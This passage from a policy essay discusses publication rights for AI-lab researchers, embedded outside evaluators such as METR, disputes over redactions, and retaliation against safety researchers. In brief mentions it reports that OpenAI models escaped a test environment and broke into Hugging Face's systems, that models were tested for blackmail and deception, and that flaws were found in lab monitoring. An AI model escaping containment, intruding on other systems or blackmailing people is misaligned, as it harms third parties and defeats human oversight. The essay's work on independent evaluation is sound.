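A public register could list each study's question, method and planned end date, and later record whether the lab finished it. But in Dahm and colleagues' model, a register that lists only the studies a company starts discourages research, because readers take a missing result as bad news. If they always did so, the dependence study would be worth only 0.010 to the lab, which could most easily stay off the register by not starting the study.

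Publicly listing the proposals that managers refuse can reduce avoidance, because the lab can no longer escape attention by refusing a study. With the publication right alone, running the study leaves the lab about 0.004 worse off than refusing it. To make the study worth running, a visible refusal therefore has to do the lab only slightly more harm than that, or about 6% of the damage from a published bad result. If readers assume the worst about every missing result, the harm has to be 0.02, or about 29% of that damage.

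A lab would probably complain that the register revealed its plans to competitors, but entries could be brief. In 2025 Project Zero began publishing a notice about a week after reporting a flaw. The notice gives the company and product affected and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details.

Labs also refuse proposals for ordinary reasons, and a single refusal is weak evidence of avoidance if a lab can fund only one proposal in ten. Approval rates by subject would be more informative. If a lab approved 40% of proposals about its agents and 5% of those about its users' mental health, outsiders could reasonably ask why. But managers could keep the second rate up by privately discouraging researchers from submitting proposals on that subject.

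### What evaluators inside labs can publish

Outside evaluators working inside AI labs already have something close to a publication right, although it comes from contracts the labs chose to sign. A METR employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic found weaknesses in its monitoring systems in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic fixed one of the faults in less than a day. That July and August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from their report except an agreed description of the work.

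Earlier evaluators often had much less time than a six-month study of users would require. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside groups had less than a week to test one Claude model before its release.

Anthropic made its arrangement with METR continuous in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto the six-member team's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

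In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models work. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Charnock and colleagues recommend firmer terms. Evaluators would work inside the lab continuously, have the same access as comparable employees, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The lab could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the text and state whether the removals affected their conclusions. A senior employee would oversee the lab's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. The lab would also promise not to sue evaluators who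 test its systems in good faith within the agreed limits, as companies often do for people who look for software flaws.

Weaker options include publishing only a summary, or only the fact that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a lab block publication of the findings, as long as the evaluators could reveal the review's purpose and dates. They think this might persuade more labs to take part, but it would bring back the veto that a publication right is supposed to remove.

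Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that labs may fear the reputational and legal consequences of what evaluators find. While assessments are voluntary, careful labs take on a risk that others can avoid by refusing evaluators, so fewer labs may take part, or they may allow less access. If a lab can also choose when a review happens, it may prefer times when it expects good news. Staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluators can't see. Economists have the same worry about testing, and here it applies to an arrangement that labs have adopted. However, Charnock and colleagues present these effects as possibilities and have no data on how often they occur.

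SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw, and is too close to the company to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That disagreement was fairly mild, so it doesn't show what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that threatened a product.

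None of this would necessarily produce a study of dependence. The minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend covers monitoring of AI agents, limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended. Their list of possible extensions doesn't mention users' mental health either.

### Redactions and who checks them

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that labs be able to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. In practice, an unfavorable finding can also contain information that labs could remove.

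The clearest example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from the report, a broader right than in Amodei's proposal. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The contract let METR disclose that evidence had been removed, and METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

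Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Both versions may be accurate, but the public wording would probably lead readers to imagine a smaller number.

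In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. The November report fell well short of her standard because readers mostly had to trust METR's judgement about evidence they couldn't see.

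A committee of the UK Parliament then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that the missing material could help other AI developers, but accepted that removing it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity didn't prevent Anthropic from sharing the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

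An outside arbiter could settle disputes like this by reading the full text in confidence and deciding whether each redaction protects a real secret. The arbiter would need to understand the research and decide quickly, since a year-long dispute is almost as useful to a lab as a veto. A small body with a duty of secrecy would probably worry labs less than a parliamentary committee would.

However, stricter control of redactions can discourage studies. Suppose the lab in the example used confidentiality as an excuse to block 40% of the papers its researchers wanted to publish. The chance of exposure would fall from 55% to 37%, the study would be worth 0.032, and the lab would run it. If an honest arbiter then allowed every paper, the lab would refuse the study again. An arbiter makes the right more valuable once a study exists, so it works best alongside terms that penalize refusal or make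 bad news less damaging.

Redaction should be a smaller problem for the dependence study than for METR's report. A competitor would have little use for answers to questions about loneliness, though it might want the usage data.

### Protection from retaliation

A researcher won't use the right if she may lose her job for it. If she earns $400,000 a year and thinks each paper she publishes has a 10% chance of getting her dismissed and leaving her out of work for six months, her expected loss is $20,000 per paper, not counting the damage to her career.

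OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it would be to write protection for researchers into a publication right. The company said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

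Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Under either account, a law that protected only the publication of a paper might not have covered the researchers, because the dispute was about conversations with an evaluator. To be useful, a law would have to protect the steps that lead to publication, such as discussing data with colleagues, asking an evaluator to check it and challenging a redaction. The protection would have to begin when a researcher proposes the study, since a 90-day delay before publication also gives a hostile manager 90 days to find a reason to dismiss the researcher.

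Labs must still be able to punish real breaches of confidentiality. If a researcher sends an evaluator the design of an unreleased model without permission, an adverse finding in the same message shouldn't protect her. A court or arbitrator could ask the lab to show that it had punished similar breaches the same way when no adverse finding was involved. Dismissal is the most visible kind of retaliation. A lab could instead give the researcher less computing time or move her to another project, and retaliation of either kind is much harder to prove.

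### Binding every lab

A lab that publishes alone can look worse than a rival that never investigated, as Zuckerberg complained when he compared his company with Apple.

If researchers at every lab had the right, a bad result about one chatbot would probably do less damage, because customers would expect similar news about the others. In the example, the damage would have to fall by at least 22% for the lab to still run the study. Anthropic published blackmail results for 16 models from several companies, which suggests that comparisons help, though nobody measured by how much.

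Labs can share some of this risk without a law. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models, so none of them was evaluated alone. METR said the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a company can keep that pledge without letting its own staff publish anything.

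Applying a publication right to every lab wouldn't stop them from waiting for each other to do the research, as drug companies seem to have done. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making the labs share the cost of one study that covers all of their chatbots.

### The dependence study under five designs

The table shows how much the lab in the example gains from the dependence study after paying for it. A negative number means the lab would rather not do the study. One manager thinks good and bad results are equally likely, and the other thinks a bad result is 80% likely. The repair delay reduces the damage from exposure by 30%. In the last row, the evaluators pay for the study and publish every result.

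| Design | Even odds | 80% chance of a bad result | Easiest way to avoid the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right | 0.012 | −0.018 | Keep the result private |
| Bare right to publish results | −0.004 | −0.043 | Outsource the study, stop it early or refuse it |
| Right with a repair delay | 0.002 | −0.034 | Outsource the study |
| Right attached at registration | −0.004, but refusal is costly | −0.043, but refusal is costly | Discourage the proposal |
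| Right held by embedded evaluators | 0.010 | −0.038 | Leave dependence out of the agreed scope |

These figures are illustrative, and the last column is inference from how companies behaved in the earlier cases.

**Without a publication right**, the manager who thinks good and bad results are equally likely approves the study, and the lab hides a bad result. Hiding it does the lab little harm unless the result leaks or a court demands it. The manager who expects a bad result doesn't approve the study even though the lab could keep the result private, so a publication right can't discourage that study.

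Under a bare right to publish results, a lab can refuse a study without anyone outside noticing, but it gives up the 0.012 it would have gained from doing the study privately. Outsourcing the study still gains the lab about 0.007, so a right that covers only employees mostly moves the work to contractors. If the right also covers contractors but not unfinished studies, the lab can start the study and stop it when the early results look bad. It then loses the money already spent, and an angry researcher may describe what she saw.

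If the publication right included a repair delay, the manager who sees even odds would now approve the study, but only just. The lab would still gain more by outsourcing the study, so the delay works only if contractors also have the right. Then 55% of bad results would reach the public, compared with 10% under no right. The lab could still approve a survey too short or too small to find much. This would save money, but a good result from a weak survey would impress fewer customers and regulators.

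**A right attached at registration.** The researcher enters her proposal in the public register before her manager decides, and she gains the right to publish if the manager approves it. A manager who sees even odds of a bad result will approve the study only if refusing it would do the lab more than 6% of the harm that publishing a bad result would. For a manager who expects bad news, the threshold is 61%, or about 48% with the repair delay included. One more refusal on a long list is unlikely to do that much harm, so the register would probably have the least effect at labs that already suspect their chatbot is harmful. A lab can also persuade the researcher not to submit the proposal, which does the lab almost no harm unless she complains.

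**A right held by embedded evaluators.** The manager can't cancel a study that the evaluators choose and pay for, provided their contract covers dependence and gives them the data. A lab that thinks good and bad news are equally likely would have some reason to agree, because good news from an independent evaluator is valuable and the lab would spend only some staff time. A lab that expects bad news would leave dependence out of the contract, refuse to share the usage records or decline to renew the agreement. At present, this would do the lab little harm, because the public arrangements focus on other risks. It would do more harm if the evaluators could publish a list of the subjects and data they had requested and the lab's reasons for refusing. A lab could still end the arrangement, but Anthropic and OpenAI have announced theirs and would have to explain why.
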